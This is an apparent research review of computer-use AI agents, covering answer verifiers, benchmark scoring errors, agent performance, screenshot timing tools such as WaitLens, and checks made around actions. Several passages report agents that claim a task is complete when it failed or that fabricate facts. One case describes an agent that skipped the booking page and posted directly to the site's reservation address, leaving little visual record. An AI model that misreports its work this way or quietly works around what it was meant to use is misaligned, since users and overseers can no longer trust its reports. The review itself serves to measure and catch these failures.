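Although the new design raised overall agreement more than the new model did, the new model was far more effective at reducing false positives, which matter most for catching unsupported answers. With a weak model, the Universal Verifier would still pass about a third of the failed runs.

Human labels are imperfect too. An expert on the team reviewed 30 runs that human annotators for another benchmark, AgentRewardBench, had marked as successes, and judged eight to be failures. In one of the eight, the agent was asked to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a picture of a phone screen.

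### How many claims were unsupported?

Rosset and colleagues then applied the Universal Verifier to almost 3,000 runs from three web benchmarks. The runs came from Fara-7B and from a GPT-5 agent that received screenshots with numbered marks on the parts of the page it could use.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success by the benchmark's own verifier | Success by the Universal Verifier | Hallucination errors per run |
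|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% | 0.424 |
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% | 0.821 |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% | 0.404 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% | 0.905 |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% | 0.495 |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% | 1.078 |

"Hallucination" here covers contradictions and fabrications about either a fact on a page or something the agent did. The figures are averages per run, and one run can contain several hallucinations, so GPT-5's 0.424 on WebVoyager means that at most 42.4% of its runs contained any.

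On WebVoyager, hallucination was the most common error for both agents. On the other two benchmarks, the GPT-5 agent made about twice as many execution and strategy errors, such as skipping part of the task.

The gap between 90.6% and 71.0% suggests that WebVoyager's verifier accepts many wrong answers. WebVoyager's verifier passed 72% of the GPT-5 runs that the Universal Verifier rejected. But this comparison assumes the Universal Verifier is correct, and it is known to reject some true successes, so some of the gap must come from its own errors.

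The true success rates are hard to estimate. If the error rates from the 140 labelled runs also applied to Fara-7B's WebVoyager runs, its real success rate would be about 55%, roughly midway between the two verifiers' figures of 37.9% and 74.6%. The same correction gives the GPT-5 agent a success rate above 100%, because a verifier that rejects 32% of successes would pass only 68% of runs even if every run succeeded, and this one passed 71.0%. It must therefore reject a smaller share of the GPT-5 agent's successes, but nobody labelled a sample of that agent's runs to measure it.

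The error counts also aren't broken down by cause. A misread digit, a number recalled from training and a claim about a page that hadn't finished loading would all count as hallucinations. The verifier's list of failure types includes pages that fail to open but not reading a page before it loads, so the counts can't be used to tell whether doing so leads to made-up answers.

### Correct runs that benchmarks reject

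Benchmarks also wrongly score some runs as failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 23 of these verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases, the benchmark's checking program rejected a valid result. In the other seven, the task was impossible to complete. Given the sample size, the true rate of wrong verdicts could plausibly be from 10% to 22%.

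In one run on the WebArena benchmark, an agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book but was marked as failing. One OSWorld task called for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information. Another agent was looking for a place to eat when its search engine returned an error and Google then required a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors.

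Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, judged every run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the 150 runs, including all those on which the models disagreed. Without the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed its verdict on 12 runs and found 8 successes that the benchmarks had wrongly rejected, down from 14. Claude found 6, down from 10. Checking only text logs would therefore have missed many of the benchmarks' mistakes.

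The audit also classified the 122 runs that really had failed:

| Main cause | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and feedback | 48 | 39.3% |
| Planning | 43 | 35.2% |
| Carrying out the action | 17 | 13.9% |
| Other or unclear | 14 | 11.5% |

In 36 of the 48 runs labeled "verification and feedback", the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". Only four runs failed mainly because the agent skipped a check or got it wrong, and another eight because it stopped too early. The label therefore doesn't mean that agents often reported success without checking.

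The audit has no category for false reports, and it classifies each failed run by the earliest mistake that made it fail. If an agent misunderstood the task and later invented an answer, the run would count as a planning failure. These figures therefore give little indication of how common unsupported answers are.

A program could find the repeated clicks with little computation by searching for identical actions followed by identical screenshots. Dong, Ma and colleagues caution that this search would also flag agents that were waiting for a page to load, and they haven't tested it.

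The audit covered only runs that benchmarks had marked as failures, so it can't show how many runs were wrongly marked as passes. Its 15.3% figure can't be used to correct the success rates that Rosset and colleagues reported, which come from different tasks and agents.

### How well do current agents perform?

The best agents now do very well on short office tasks and much worse on long ones.

| Test | Published | Typical task | Best result |
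|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | December 2026 | Edit files in Excel, Word or PowerPoint | 98% of available points |
| OSWorld-Pro | September 2026 | About nine steps that depend on one another, across several applications | 77.7% of tasks completed |
| OSWorld 2.0 | June 2026 | Work that takes a person a median of 1.6 hours | 20.6% of tasks completed |

Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports the highest score, 98%, which GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each achieved on 52 tasks in the web versions of Microsoft's office programs. The agents worked only from screenshots, with no text from inside the document, and a program checked the saved files. Most of the points the leading models lost were on two tasks that involved following a drawn line. Claude Opus 5.5 made no mistakes on the other 50.

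These results don't carry over to all computer work. On the long *OS-Omni* tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 68.5%.

The scores of Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, depend heavily on the benchmark. It scored 83.5% on a corrected version of OSWorld, whose tasks take a person about two minutes, and it had the best results on both OSWorld-Pro and OSWorld 2.0. *OSWorld 2.0* reports a score of 54.8% with partial credit, so the model usually did a good part of the work before something went wrong. The agents in that study could generally operate the software. They failed more often because they forgot a condition in the instructions, missed a message that arrived partway through, guessed when they could have asked the user, or skipped a final check. They devoted less than 7% of their effort to finding and fixing their own errors. The study doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

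Scores on OSWorld 2.0 don't purely measure how well agents read a screen. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) describes a task in which GPT-5.5 had to book a hotel suite. Instead of using the page, the model searched the website's code for the address that accepts reservations and sent the booking there. Steelman Labs is developing a different kind of agent, so it has an interest in pointing out such weaknesses. Even so, an agent that bypasses the screen may leave no screenshot of what it did.

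OSWorld-Pro tracks progress through a run as well as the final result. Its judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, receives every screenshot of a run in a single request and marks which of the task's subgoals the agent completed. It matched the human labels on 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for a second human. Rosset and colleagues had argued that too many screenshots at once overload a model. Newer models may need less help selecting them, but the two studies used different tasks and labels, and neither tested both methods on the same runs.

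The OSWorld-Pro judge was much worse at recognising impossible subgoals, such as choosing a menu option that didn't exist. People marked the subgoal as impossible in 15.3% of labels, but the judge did so in only 5.1%. A judge like this would be a poor check on an agent's report that something can't be done.

A study of 45 commercial browsing agents by the company Decodo did not measure whether the agents' reports were true, and its scores are hard to interpret. None of the agents got full marks, according to TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* (September 2026). *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives a fuller account of the method. Decodo first rated how clearly each vendor documented ten functions, such as filling in forms and making purchases, and then tested only selected claims, so a low score can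 mean that a vendor's documentation is poor. TechRadar concludes that agents can often reach a checkout but can't complete a purchase, yet six products got full marks for purchases.

### Do the newest agents admit their mistakes?

The best current evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, which compared agents' reports with the files they had saved. Across all the models tested, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of these (87%) the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

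The 87% figure covers only attempts that fell short of full marks, so it isn't the share of all reports that are false. For the leading models, most attempts got full marks and were left out. The figure also includes weaker models and attempts with only a small error. A better reading is that the newest agents seldom fail at this kind of work, but when they do, they usually don't tell the user. In Smyth and colleagues' study, coding agents gave misleading reports on roughly 80% of incomplete reviews, a similar share, although the two studies define a bad report differently.

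Many of these agents probably had no sign that anything was wrong. Artificial Analysis examined where seven models lost points and attributed 48% to 100% of each model's losses to misreading the screen. Five lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. An agent that copies a wrong number into a spreadsheet and then reports that the work is done has made a false report, but it hasn't necessarily invented anything. The test checked files, not the evidence behind each statement, so it can't show how many reports contained fabrications. Rosset and colleagues counted contradictions and fabrications for GPT-5, but there appears to be no similar count for these newer models.

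Repeating the task is an unreliable way to find such errors. For four of the models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong in every attempt. An agent that reports the same number twice may have misread the screen the same way both times.

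## How long should an agent wait before looking?

A longer pause gives a page more time to load, but it slows down every step. Developers have four main ways of deciding when the pause should end:

| Policy | The pause ends when | Why it may end too early | Why it may last too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pause | A set time has passed | The page is slower than the developer expected | The page was ready long before |
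| Browser signal | The browser reports an event, such as a quiet network | The event comes before the content | A busy page never produces the event |
| Wait action | A time chosen by the model has passed | The model mistakes an unfinished page for a finished one, or guesses too low | The model guesses too high |
| Readiness classifier | A trained model judges the screen ready | The classifier passes an unfinished screen | The classifier rejects a finished one |

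None of them stops the screen from changing later, while the model is computing its next action.

### Fixed pauses

OSWorld lets developers set a pause after each action. Its *DesktopEnv Interface Documentation* labels this setting a "CRITICAL PARAMETER" and warns that if the pause is too short, the agent may see the screen as it was before the action.

OSWorld has no single default pause. The basic example in its documentation uses 2 seconds, and its commands for running the benchmark use 3. Scripts for individual agents have their own defaults, which in copies of the code on Hugging Face are 0 seconds for OpenAI's o3 and 1 second for an agent called AutoGLM. A comparison of two agents may therefore partly reflect their pauses, unless the researchers used the same setting for both.

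Timing can also spoil a task before the agent starts. XLANG, the group behind OSWorld, gives the example of a task in which the agent must copy a picture to the position of the text cursor. The benchmark first has to open the document and put the cursor in the right place. If the document opens slowly, the setup may go wrong and the agent may fail even if it makes no mistakes.

Anthropic's reference implementation, the sample program it offers developers, originally waited 2 seconds after a click or a keyboard shortcut "to let things settle" before taking a screenshot, according to a copy of the October 2024 code on Glama, a directory of tools for AI agents. After typing text, it took the screenshot immediately, so an agent that typed "Lisbon" into an airport field might miss the list of suggestions that opens a moment later. A code sample in Anthropic's current documentation waits only 0.5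 seconds after a click. These values don't show how long agents wait in finished products, because developers can change them.

### What a 20-second pause costs

Ikeura and colleagues measured the effect of a long pause at Meituan, a Chinese company that offers food delivery and hotel booking. Meituan uses agents to test its mobile services on many kinds of phone, and its harness waited 20 seconds after every action to give slow phones time to respond.

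The researchers collected 100 screen recordings, containing 468 clicks, from four low-end phones on slow networks. For each click, two people independently marked when the screen was ready, and a third settled any disagreements. The median loading time was 6.97 seconds, and 98.9% of the screens were ready within 20 seconds. An agent that waited 20 seconds after every click would wait an average of 12.58 seconds longer than necessary, or 62.9% of its waiting time.

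The pauses took up 42.3% of the time in these steps, and model calls took 54.8%. Model calls had an even larger share in the OSWorld runs that Abhyankar and colleagues timed. The Meituan percentages imply that an average step lasted about 47 seconds. A perfect policy would have ended each pause as soon as the screen was ready, reducing the average step to about 35 seconds, roughly a quarter less.

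### Browser signals

When the agent works in a browser, the harness can wait for the browser to report that something has finished. Browserless' *WaitUntil option for Puppeteer and Playwright* lists the usual signals in the order in which they occur:

- **domcontentloaded:** the browser has loaded and parsed the HTML.
- **load:** the browser has also loaded resources such as stylesheets and images.
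- **networkidle:** the page has had no network connections for at least half a second.

The first two can come before the content the agent needs, such as the fares on a flight search page. If the fares then appear without the browser opening a new page, the browser doesn't fire a second "load" event.

Waiting for a quiet network solves part of this problem, because the request for the fares counts as activity. But a page that asks its server for updates several times a second never leaves a gap of half a second, and a page with a live chat window may keep a connection open the whole time. agent-browser's *Diffing*, a guide to a browser tool for agents, warns that such pages can keep the quiet-network signal from ever arriving. Grafana discourages developers from waiting for a quiet network in tests and recommends checking for specific content instead.

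Waiting for the network to go quiet can also end the pause too soon. A page's code may take a second to process one reply before it requests the fares, and the network is quiet during that second.

An agent can also wait until the DOM, the browser's internal tree of the page, stops changing. But a countdown timer can keep changing the DOM indefinitely, and a page that is waiting for a slow server may not change it at all. Glama's *browser wait* describes a tool that requires both an unchanging DOM and a quiet network. This handles the slow server, because the unanswered request keeps the network busy, but it doesn't solve the problem with the timer.

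Harnesses usually set a time limit so that the agent doesn't wait forever. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent, the default limit for opening a page is 30 seconds. If the page has started to open but "load" hasn't fired by then, the agent gets the tab anyway, and OpenClaw's *Browser agent tools* notes that the page may still be loading.

Waiting for specific text is often better. The browser tools described in Playwright's *Waiting* normally wait for page loads and network activity to settle, but an agent can also ask them to wait until "Upload complete" appears or "Loading..." disappears. This works well if the agent knows what the page will say. But if the agent changes the date of a flight search, waiting for a "€" sign is useless because the old fares already contain one.

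Software-testing researchers have developed more precise methods, some of which Ikeura and colleagues review. One identifies the DOM changes that the next test step depends on and waits for them. Another, TurboDroid, analyses an Android app's code and monitors the running app to determine when each button is usable. These methods need access to the page or the app, which an agent that sees only pixels doesn't have.

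### Letting the model decide

A model can also request a pause. Anthropic's computer tool has a wait action of up to 300 seconds, and Anthropic's browser tool has one of up to 30 seconds.

The model can request a wait before it has seen the result of an action, for example by sending a click, a 5-second wait and a screenshot request together. The length of the wait is still a guess, but the model can allow more time for a large upload than for a menu. Alternatively, the model can take a screenshot first and wait only if it sees a spinner. This requires an extra model call, which gives the page several more seconds to load.

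The second approach fails if the model doesn't notice that the page is unfinished. Ikeura and colleagues showed Qwen3.8-Max, a large general-purpose model, a series of screenshots of each loading page and asked whether the page was ready in the latest one. It called 74.94% of the unready screens ready. Qwen3-VL-2B, a much smaller model, did so for 75.41%.

Those figures may be too pessimistic for an agent. The test didn't give the models the last action or the task's requirements, whereas an agent that has just searched for flights can infer that fares should appear. The test also required a verdict on every screen, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would choose to wait during a real task.

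### Classifiers that look at one screenshot

Developers of automated app tests faced the same problem before language models could operate phones. *Efficiency Matters* (Feng, Xie and Chen, 2022) studied three programs that tap through Android apps looking for bugs. With a pause of 0.2 seconds between actions, an average of 24% of actions took place on a partly drawn screen. Most of these screens were still changing from one page to the next. Others showed a loading indicator or had grey areas where content was missing.

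Feng and colleagues then built AdaT, a small image classifier that predicts from a single screenshot whether a screen is fully drawn. They trained it on frames from about 36,000 recordings of people using apps. A program labelled the frames, treating a screen as fully drawn if it stayed almost the same for at least five frames. During a test, AdaT checks a live stream of the screen, and the testing program moves on when AdaT classifies the screen as fully drawn or after one second, whichever comes first.

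On apps that it hadn't seen in training, 99.9% of the screens AdaT called finished were finished according to the automatic labels. It also worked well in a live test, in which Feng and colleagues replayed the steps leading to 18 known crashes:

| Waiting method | Crashes reproduced | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pause of 0.2 s | 8 of 18 | 13.0 s |
| Fixed pause of 0.6 s | 14 of 18 | 17.0 s |
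| Fixed pause of 1 s | 16 of 18 | 20.8 s |
| Compare successive frames | 17 of 18 | 22.9 s |
| Wait for all of the app's resources | 18 of 18 | 31.3 s |
| AdaT | 18 of 18 | 15.9 s |

This is good evidence that acting too early can change the outcome of a run. In one failure, the program tapped the place where an object was supposed to be while the object was still moving. But these programs followed a fixed script, so unlike an agent, they couldn't notice a mistake and try again.

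Ikeura and colleagues tested the released version of AdaT on 848 screens from Meituan's phones. About half were unready, but AdaT classified all 848 as ready. The researchers hadn't retrained it on Meituan's apps, and an earlier project had needed new training data to adapt AdaT to WeChat. The two teams also defined a finished screen differently. In AdaT's training data, almost any screen that held still for a few frames was labeled finished, even if the main content was missing, while Meituan's team required the screen to show the main response to the last action.

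### How WaitLens works

WaitLens, the tool that Ikeura and colleagues built, looks at how the screen has changed as well as how it looks now. It replaces the fixed pause and leaves the rest of the agent as it is. After each action, it takes these steps:

1. It captures the screen every 0.25 seconds.
2. It gives a small model the screenshot from before the action, up to four recent screenshots and the current one.
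3. The model answers "ready" or "not ready".
4. After two "ready" answers in a row, WaitLens passes the latest screenshot to the agent. If this hasn't happened within 20 seconds, it passes on whatever is on the screen.

The recent screenshots form a sliding window. If t₀ is the time when the action finished and Δ is the interval between screenshots, check number k takes place at tₖ = t₀ + kΔ, and the window contains

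Hₖ = [I(tₖ₋ₙ), …, I(tₖ₋₁)], with n = min(K, k − 1)

where I(t) is the screenshot at time t and K is the maximum number of earlier screenshots, here four. At 0.75 seconds, the window contains the images from 0.25 and 0.50 seconds. By 1.50 seconds, it contains those from 0.50 to 1.25 seconds and has dropped the oldest. The input therefore stops growing after about a second, however long the page takes. WaitLens also shrinks the earlier screenshots and joins them into a strip to save computation.

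The researchers started with Qwen3-VL-2B and trained it on recordings in which people had marked when each screen was ready. Training it only on regularly spaced screenshots could have taught it a shortcut. Suppose a page takes six seconds to load. During the first second, the window of screenshots is only partly full and the page isn't ready, so the model could learn that a partly full window means "not ready". That rule would be wrong on a fast phone, where a page may be ready after half a second.

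Ikeura and colleagues addressed this with temporal resampling, which chooses the length of the history independently of the time of the current screenshot:

1. For each recording, they split the time before the screen was ready into three equal parts, and did the same with the time after.
2. They picked the current screenshot at a random moment within one of these parts.
3. For a history of n images, they divided the time between the action and the current screenshot into n equal parts and picked one random image from each.
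4. They selected examples so that ready and unready screens both had a balanced mix of short and full histories.

A screen that has been ready for seconds can appear with no earlier images, and one from early in loading can appear with four. Varying the gaps between images also imitates faster and slower phones.

The table gives the results on the 848 test screens.

| Model | Accuracy | Unready screens called ready | Ready screens called unready | Median time per check |
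|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaT | 49.17% | 100% | 0% | 0.026 s |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 54.13% | 75.41% | 15.35% | 0.153 s |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 59.55% | 74.94% | 4.80% | 1.607 s |
| WaitLens without resampling | 83.96% | 29.47% | 2.16% | 0.232 s |
| WaitLens | 86.08% | 24.59% | 2.88% | 0.243 s |

Most of the improvement came from training on this task. Resampling helped less, but it reduced the more dangerous error of calling an unready screen ready. WaitLens still made that error on about a quarter of the unready screens. All the test screens came from three tasks, so the percentages could be quite different for other apps.

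### Does WaitLens beat a fixed pause?

Ikeura and colleagues then compared complete waiting policies by applying each one to the same recordings of 3,868 actions from Meituan's daily tests. They included the time that WaitLens and AdaT needed for their checks. In the table, unnecessary waiting is the time spent after the screen was ready.

| Policy | Premature observations | Average wait | Average unnecessary waiting |
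|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 1 s | 71.79% | 1.0 s | 0.07 s |
| Fixed 2 s | 23.60% | 2.0 s | 0.64 s |
| Fixed 3 s | 13.16% | 3.0 s | 1.47 s |
| Fixed 5 s | 8.04% | 5.0 s | 3.27 s |
| Fixed 10 s | 2.25% | 10.0 s | 8.03 s |
| Fixed 20 s | 0.13% | 20.0 s | 17.96 s |
| AdaT | 90.80% | 1.9 s | 1.46 s |
| WaitLens | 15.64% | 2.2 s | 0.90 s |

In the paper's main result, WaitLens reduced unnecessary waiting by 95% compared with Meituan's 20-second pause. But 20 seconds was far too long for most of these screens. Simply shortening the pause to 3 seconds would have reduced unnecessary waiting by 92%, with slightly fewer premature observations than WaitLens.

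WaitLens has a modest advantage over a well-chosen fixed pause. A fixed pause of 2.2 seconds would probably have produced premature observations in about 20% of cases, compared with 15.64% for WaitLens. Compared with the 3-second pause, WaitLens saved about 0.8 seconds per action but produced 2.5 more premature observations per 100 actions.

But Ikeura and colleagues point out that a developer can't know the best fixed pause in advance. The screens in this comparison took an average of about 2 seconds to be ready, while those in the study of slow phones averaged more than 7. The median for the slow screens was 6.97 seconds, so a 3-second pause would have been too short for over half of them. WaitLens could have kept waiting, but the paper doesn't report how well it would have done on those 468 clicks.

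WaitLens's overall rate of returning too early may be slightly too high for a screenshot-based agent. More than half of the recordings came from cameras pointed at phones, and WaitLens returned too early in 17.74% of cases on those recordings. The rate was 12.87% on recordings taken directly from the screen, which are closer to what an agent sees.

Ikeura and colleagues describe two typical mistakes. In some cases, the page's outline was visible but its main content was missing. For example, a shop's name had appeared but its list of offers hadn't. In others, the page looked complete and then changed. One screen showed a voucher's price when WaitLens judged it ready, but the price later changed. An agent could report the outdated price and have a screenshot that matched it. The researchers suggest giving the model the last action and the goal of the test, to indicate what content should appear.

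### The risk over 30 steps

A small risk at each step adds up over a long run. If r is the chance of a premature observation at one step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 steps is

P = 1 − (1 − r)³⁰

For the 10-second pause, r is 0.0225, so P = 1 − 0.9775³⁰, or about 50%. The table applies the same formula to the other policies.

| Policy | Chance of at least one premature observation | Expected number | Total wait |
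|---|---|---|---|
| WaitLens | 99% | 4.7 | 67 s |
| Fixed 3 s | 99% | 3.9 | 90 s |
| Fixed 5 s | 92% | 2.4 | 150 s |
| Fixed 10 s | 50% | 0.7 | 300 s |
| Fixed 20 s | 4% | 0.04 | 600 s |

So an agent that uses WaitLens will almost certainly look too early at least once in a run of this length. Nearly eliminating that risk would take ten minutes of waiting.

Real steps aren't independent, because a slow phone or a bad connection affects many steps in the same run. Premature observations would therefore cluster in some runs, and fewer runs would contain at least one than the table suggests, though the average number per run would stay the same. The figures also depend on the agent's pages loading about as fast as those in Meituan's daily tests.

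### How many premature observations do harm?

As the fare example showed, a screenshot taken too early can be harmless if the model sees the spinner and waits. Even if the model clicks too early, the click may have no effect, and the agent can continue normally once the next screenshot shows the full page.

The number of harmful cases therefore depends on how often a premature observation leads to a serious mistake, which nobody appears to have measured. If one in 20 did, about 21% of 30-step runs with WaitLens would contain at least one such mistake, compared with about 3% with a 10-second pause. If only one in 200 did, the risk with WaitLens would be about 2%, and few developers would accept nearly four extra minutes of waiting to avoid it.

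Ikeura and colleagues compared waiting policies on recordings, so their comparison can't show how much a policy affects success. In a recording, the next action is always the one the original agent took, whatever screenshot a waiting policy would have returned. A live agent might click something else, recover, or give a wrong answer. To measure the effect, researchers would have to run the same agent on the same tasks with different waiting policies, and repeat this many times because network delays vary from run to run. Ikeura and colleagues also say such live tests are necessary.

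The harm probably depends on the step as well. An agent may correct a mistake in the middle of a run after seeing a later screenshot, but the screenshot from which it reads its answer may be the last. It could use short waits for most steps and a long one before reading a result. With WaitLens for 29 steps and a 10-second pause for the last, the total wait would be about 74 seconds, and at Meituan's loading speeds the last screenshot would be premature in 2.25% of runs. The model could do this with its wait action, although it would have to recognise that it was about to read the answer.

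## What do checks during a task catch and miss?

A model can misread even a perfectly timed screenshot or make up a fare, so developers also add checks. These can run before an action, after it, or before the agent gives its answer. The table shows which failures in the fare example each check should catch, based on working through the example rather than on tests.

| Failure | Compare screens before the click | Judge the result after the click | Require a source for the answer |
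|---|---|---|---|
| The agent looks before the full results load | No, but it can stop the click that follows | Yes, if the model notices the spinner | No |
| The click meant for Sort ticks a checkbox | Yes | Yes, if the model notices the tick | No |
| The model takes "Recommended" to mean cheapest first | No | Only if the model rechecks the order | Only if the source has to show the order |
| The agent reports €149 | No | No | Yes |

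### Before an action: has the screen changed?

The average gap of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action, which Su and colleagues cite, comes from Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*. Xu timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks and found gaps from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Xu then built a check that takes a new screenshot just before each click and makes three comparisons with the moment when the model last looked:

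1. **The click target.** The check cuts out a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the target in both screenshots and scores how similar the two squares are, with 1 meaning identical. Below 0.92, it cancels the click.
2. **The rest of the screen.** It counts the pixels whose brightness has changed noticeably and cancels the click if they exceed 0.2% of the total. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, that is about as many pixels as in a square 64 pixels wide.
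3. **The open windows.** It compares the lists of open windows and cancels the click if a new one has a word such as "alert" or "warning" in its title.

Xu designed this check as a security measure, in case someone deliberately changes the screen during the gap. But it works the same way whatever caused the change, so it should also stop a click after a late-loading banner has moved the Sort button.

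The check cancelled every click in 180 trials with a visible change and none in 30 ordinary trials, and it added less than 0.1 seconds per action. Thirty trials are too few to rule out false alarms, since a true rate of almost 10% could still produce none. Xu also set the thresholds on a quiet Ubuntu desktop. A web page that is still loading images can easily change by more than 0.2%, so the check would probably stop many harmless clicks.

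The comparison of open windows made no difference in these trials, because the first two comparisons together caught all 180 changes. Both were needed because, according to Xu, the target comparison missed notices elsewhere on the screen, and the whole-screen comparison missed a window that opened over the target.

The check misses changes that aren't visible on screen. In another 45 trials, the page looked the same but would respond differently to a click. The check cancelled one of these clicks, and only because of unrelated flicker in the browser. Xu suggests also checking the page's underlying structure.

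Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, built a check of that kind for web browsers. When the agent looks at a page, the harness starts recording changes to the DOM (such as new elements, edited text or a disabled button) and to the size of visible elements. Just before the agent acts, the harness reads the record. If it finds any changes, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

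This check can catch changes that matter even when nothing on the page has moved. In one test, the agent has to buy a ticket if it costs $600 or less. The price is $500 when the agent sees it but rises to $700 while the model is computing. The Buy button is still in the same place, so an agent without the check clicks it and buys a ticket that is too expensive. All ten agents in the study failed on changes like this. Three of them select page elements by reference instead of by pixel position, which protected them when the layout moved but not when a price changed.

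Jiang and colleagues tested the check with a sample agent from OpenAI on 14 cases, nine on pages they built and five on real websites. They ran each case ten times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. The agent failed all 14 cases without the check and none with it. Warning the agent in the prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the action.

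That result counts wrong actions and doesn't measure task completion, so a harness that never clicked would also have had no failures. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other harmless updates can cause unnecessary stops, but they don't measure how often this happens.

Neither check tests whether the page was ready at the first screenshot. If the fares still haven't loaded just before the click, the two images match and the click goes ahead. After a cancelled click, the harness can run the model again, which can fail on a page that keeps changing, or update the pending action, which works only for changes the developer anticipated.

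*Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how often outdated targets come up in ordinary work. Its system, HCU, lets a model operate a computer through code, the accessibility tree, and screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. Before the model acts on an element in the tree, HCU checks that the same element still exists. Before the model clicks on a pixel position, HCU checks whether the arrangement of windows has changed since the last screenshot.

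In 1,083 runs of OSWorld tasks with GPT-5.4, 88 of 10,783 calls to HCU's desktop tools (0.8%) ended in an error for outdated information, or about one for every 12 runs. This rate probably understates the problem for an agent that uses only screenshots on busy web pages, because GPT-5.4 mostly used the tree and the check on pixel clicks covers only windows, not their contents. That check would have missed the banner in the fare example.

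### After an action: did it work?

Anthropic's documentation warns that Claude may assume the outcomes of its actions, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after each step, judge whether the step worked, and try again if it didn't. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors, includes a more detailed prompt. It tells the agent to compare windows, buttons, text and the cursor with an image of the state it should return to, and not to report success until it has checked a new screenshot.

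An instruction may not be enough for a model that has rarely encountered failure. *GUI-Reflection* (2025) noted that most models for operating screens had learned from recordings with almost no mistakes, and added training in recognising and correcting errors. *BacktrackAgent* (2025) used separate modules to detect and correct errors. In one run, its agent had to find a route to a nearby restaurant in a map app but opened a page of saved addresses. One module flagged the mistake, and another replaced the action with a search for nearby restaurants.

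In *Don't Act Blindly*, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to check its actions by predicting the effect of each one, such as a menu opening, and comparing the next screenshot with that prediction. During training, the model lost four times as many points for reporting that a failed action had worked as for reporting that a successful action had failed.

After training with the full method, the 3-billion-parameter model recovered from failed actions in 51.1% of cases, up from 35.0%. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 34.1% to 52.5%. Much of the smaller model's gain came from practice on examples of failure. It recovered in 44.9% of cases when the last stage of training rewarded only correct actions. Rewarding correct judgments and accurate predictions as well added about six percentage points.

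After training, the larger model also completed 25.1% of tasks on live Android apps, up from 14.9%. But the training covered ordinary actions too, so the gain can't all be attributed to checking.

Ma and colleagues changed how the model checks its work. An ordinary check judges the two screenshots at once, while their full method combines the boxes and descriptions that they also tested separately:

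1. A program compares the screenshots pixel by pixel and draws numbered boxes around the areas that changed.
2. The model describes each change and discards irrelevant ones, such as the clock.
3. The model judges from the remaining changes and both screenshots whether the action did what the agent intended.

It raised the success rate of all four models they tested, averaged over three runs:

| Model | OSWorld, ordinary check | OSWorld, new check | Windows tasks, ordinary check | Windows tasks, new check |
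|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-32B | 37.8% | 44.9% | 29.0% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.4% | 38.4% | 31.6% | 37.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.4% | 59.7% | 47.4% | 52.9% |
| Seed 1.8 | 44.9% | 49.2% | 48.2% | 51.3% |

In one task, the agent had to enter a course in the Wednesday 12:00 slot of a spreadsheet. It entered the course but also erased the contents of other cells. The ordinary check covered only the target cell and passed the edit. The new check detected the missing text, so the agent undid the edit and tried again.

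An agent can fail to fix a mistake even after a check catches it. In another run, the agent had to move a table to the bottom of a slide but moved the text instead. The check correctly flagged the action as a failure, but the agent carried on without undoing it and saved the wrong layout.

A check after an action can also come too early. If the model must choose between success and failure while a page is still loading, it may classify a working click as a failure and click again. *EchoPath* (2026), which lets agents replay earlier work, gives its checking model two more options. "Progressed" means that the screen shows visible progress towards the goal, and "pending" means that the screen appears to be settling and nothing is clearly wrong.

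Checking only the settled screen can miss a confirmation message that has already disappeared. The verifier in *TutorialGUI* (2026) can therefore use a screenshot taken immediately after the action as evidence of a brief message, and a later one to confirm that the application has settled. Its prompt also includes an instruction not to trust the agent's claims of completion.

### A text record of each change

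After an action in the accessibility tree, HCU compares the tree with an earlier version and returns the differences as text, so the model doesn't have to find them in a screenshot. The text might show that a checkbox called "Interface" went from unchecked to checked, or that a dialog called "Insert Sheet" opened. If HCU can't determine an action's effect, it reports the effect as unknown instead of counting a delivered click as a success.

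The model can also put waits between actions in a batch. To export a file, for example, it can click Export, wait for a window named Export, type the filename, press Enter and wait for the window to close. If the window never appears, HCU stops the batch and reports how many steps it completed. This reduces the risk of compounding errors.

Wang and colleagues removed parts of HCU to see how much each contributed. The table shows averages over three runs of 361 OSWorld tasks with GPT-5.4. CUA Driver is an existing tool that can also use code, the accessibility tree and screenshots.

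| Version | Score | Model responses per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HCU | 65.6% | 28.6 | 351 s |
| Without screenshots, mouse and keyboard | 66.1% | 32.2 | 352 s |
| Without the accessibility tools | 62.8% | 33.3 | 402 s |
| Without the written guide | 64.0% | 33.5 | 386 s |
| CUA Driver | 62.3% | 40.7 | 501 s |

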